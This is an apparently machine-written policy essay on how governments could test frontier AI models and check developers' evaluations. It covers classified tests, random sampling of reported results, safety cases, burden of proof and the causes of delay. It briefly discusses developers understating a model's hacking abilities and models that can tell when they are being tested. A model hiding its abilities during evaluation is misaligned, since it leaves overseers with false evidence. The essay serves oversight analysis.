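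The secrecy of the administration's testing framework makes the worry harder to answer. The administration finalised the framework in August but had still not released it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question directly affects AISI.

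Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. Amodei would limit the blocking power to his four risks and add protections against favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Congress would probably have to pass a law anyway, because an administration needs statutory authority to require approval, according to Just Security.

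Even a lawful and fair hold on release comes too late to address the dangers of using a model inside the company, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) also stresses. To cover these dangers, regulators' right of access has to begin when employees start using the model, not when the company plans to sell it.

### What governments know that companies do not

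A company's engineers may be better than public evaluators at drawing an ability out of a model, but they may lag behind government in knowing which abilities matter most to an attacker. The AI Security Institute noted in its first year that tracing a detailed path to harm often requires highly sensitive information about methods and attackers. For example, a company might find that its model explains one step in producing a pathogen unusually well, and government scientists might know whether past weapons programmes failed at that step or found it easy.

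Only governments can run certain tests. IFP gives the example of testing whether AI systems already on classified networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit. It says nobody has had the resources to answer such questions. It also expects the American centre to build its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Energy and Homeland Security departments, which already employ specialists in these weapons.

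This approach reduces openness and speed. Staff need security clearances, classified tests need secure computers, and the agencies cannot publish much of what they find, so mistakes are harder to notice. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess, although another layer of review would take more time.

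The main weakness of classified knowledge is that knowing which ability is dangerous does not help anyone elicit it. A weapons scientist can write an excellent question and still get a poor answer because the prompt was clumsy or the token budget too small. Classified knowledge therefore helps evaluators choose tests and interpret results, but they still depend on machine-learning engineers to elicit the model's abilities.

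### Checking the developer's evidence

A public body with too few engineers to repeat everything the developer has done can instead demand the developer's tests, logs and results, rerun a sample of the tests, and concentrate on what looks wrong.

Suppose a developer reports results for 71 hacking tasks and has understated its model on seven of them. If the public body picks 20 tasks at random and reruns them properly, it has a 91% chance of including at least one of the seven:

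1 − (51 × 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45) / (71 × 70 × 69 × 68 × 67 × 66 × 65) = 0.91

A regulator needs to do 28% of the testing to have a good chance of finding out that a developer's results are unreliable. If they are, it could then rerun the rest. A developer that knows the regulator will check also has a reason to test more carefully.

Companies would have to keep complete records in a form that others can use, and the public body would have to protect those records. It would also need permission to see them, so this approach would not solve the access problem.

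Sampling a developer's test results can reveal errors in the tests it ran, but not its failure to test for a dangerous ability. The FAA had this kind of problem with the 737 MAX, because Boeing had not made clear how much its flight software had changed. A public body therefore needs some private tests of its own and a few people skilled enough to ask what is missing. Its team can be smaller than a full testing programme would need, but must be at least as skilled.

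### Making the developer prove safety

Governments could instead require the developer to show that a model is safe enough. Engineers in other fields do this with a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. Some AI companies mention safety cases in their risk management plans.

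Suppose a developer claims that its new model, as released, will not give criminals meaningful help in shutting down a hospital's computers. The easiest argument is that the model cannot carry out such an attack, and failed runs on a cyber range would support it. Now that GPT-6.2 Astra has completed Zero Energy in every run, that argument is much harder to make for the best models. The developer would have to argue instead that its safeguards refuse most such requests and that its monitors catch users who bypass them soon enough to stop the attack. A reviewer can then look for the weakest step in that argument, such as monitors that take two days to raise an alarm when the attack takes five hours.

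The burden of proof determines whether a model can be released when evidence is missing. If the government has to show that a model is dangerous, a company can release one that nobody outside has tested. Requiring the company to show that the model is safe would delay the release until it had done so. Evaluation would still lag, but the company would have a strong reason to shorten the delay, for example by giving evaluators early access or paying for more of them.

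But developers may be unable to prove what the law requires. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, as mature safety-critical industries often can. Statistical evidence is also hard to obtain. After n runs without a harmful action, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of less than one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean runs. At $10 each, these would cost $30 million, and they would prove little if the model could tell it was being tested.

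A strict standard could therefore amount to a ban on frontier models, while a loose one could lead to long documents that convince only the people who wrote them. Much depends on how the law defines "acceptably safe". No established procedure currently exists for checking, before a model is released, the developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable.

In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Marchant later recommended "soft law", which can start without a statute. It consists of guidelines, codes and private standards that courts cannot directly enforce. He recalls people insisting some 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it when he wrote. He and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism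 to ensure they delivered what they promised.

The programmes that worked better had some indirect means of enforcement. Stem-cell researchers follow agreed standards because the leading journals will not publish their work otherwise. Insurers or government buyers could similarly require a safety case for a frontier model, and they could start much sooner than a legislature. They would have less leverage over a company that can do without the insurance or the contract.

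### What could shorten each delay

The largest delays of 2026 came from budgets and political decisions, not from the limits of what anyone could measure.

| Cause of delay or understatement | Size, where known | What would shorten it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running a long test one step after another | 19 days for one MirrorCode run | Faster model service, but never to zero |
| Abilities nobody has imagined | Unknown | Incident reports and repeated testing after release |
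| Building a new cyber range | 5 months for Zero Energy | Money to build ranges in advance and keep spares |
| A small token budget | About 13 months of progress missed | Money |
| Slow recruitment | 19 months to fill the AI Office's senior scientific post | Faster hiring rules and better pay |
| Internal use before release | Rarely disclosed | A legal right of access |
| White House request to withhold models from AISI | 17 days | A decision by the two governments |
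| American pause in publication | At least 5 months | A decision by the White House |

Even a rich institute with full legal powers will face some delay, because it has to run the test, read enough of the transcripts and check for cheating. If the test is ready in advance, this could take a few days to a few weeks, depending on how thorough the work is. An ability nobody thought to test for can stay hidden for much longer, although more open-ended testing reduces this risk. For example, AISI's red team sometimes starts from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and sees how far the model gets. AISI has also suggested testing a model again when the developer adds new tools or when outsiders find a better way to use it.

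More funding could do much to ease shortages of ranges, tokens and staff, although public pay limits hiring. To get around this, IFP proposes a non-profit NIST Foundation through which philanthropies and companies could pay for fellowships and other projects. Company donations would have to be kept strictly separate from the evaluation of the donors' models.

Political will explains the rest of the lag. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed signing the executive order in May over concerns about American competitiveness, then cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Evaluators had not become three times as fast when it made that cut. Better tests would not have helped the American agency that defends critical infrastructure, because it still had no access to Mythos weeks after the release, according to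 IFP, although other parts of the government did.

### When weeks matter and when months do

An evaluation has to be finished before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. One that arrives a week later can warn people, but it cannot inform the decision to publish. The case for a compulsory hold on release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, although a hold would also be hardest to apply to them in practice, since the leading ones come from China.

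A company can withdraw or restrict a closed model, as the export controls on Fable showed, so a late finding is still useful. But attackers can use the model in the meantime. An open equivalent appears within four to seven months, so a two-week delay takes up little of that time, but a three-month delay could take up most of it. A delay of weeks also matters when a company is about to let a new model run its research systems, a decision that no public body has a regular way to influence.

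A lag of several months is tolerable for slower decisions, such as how much to spend on hospital cybersecurity or which skills a regulator should recruit, because officials need the trend more than the latest score. If they know that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, they can adjust a three-month-old result by assuming that the best models now handle tasks about 1.6 times as long.

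Legislation takes years, so even a perfectly timed evaluation will be out of date when a law takes effect. On the same trend, task lengths would grow about 200-fold in three years. Bengio and colleagues describe how a rule that depends on a fixed number can fail. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer. A law will age more slowly if it requires testing at the current frontier and lets an expert body choose and replace the tests.
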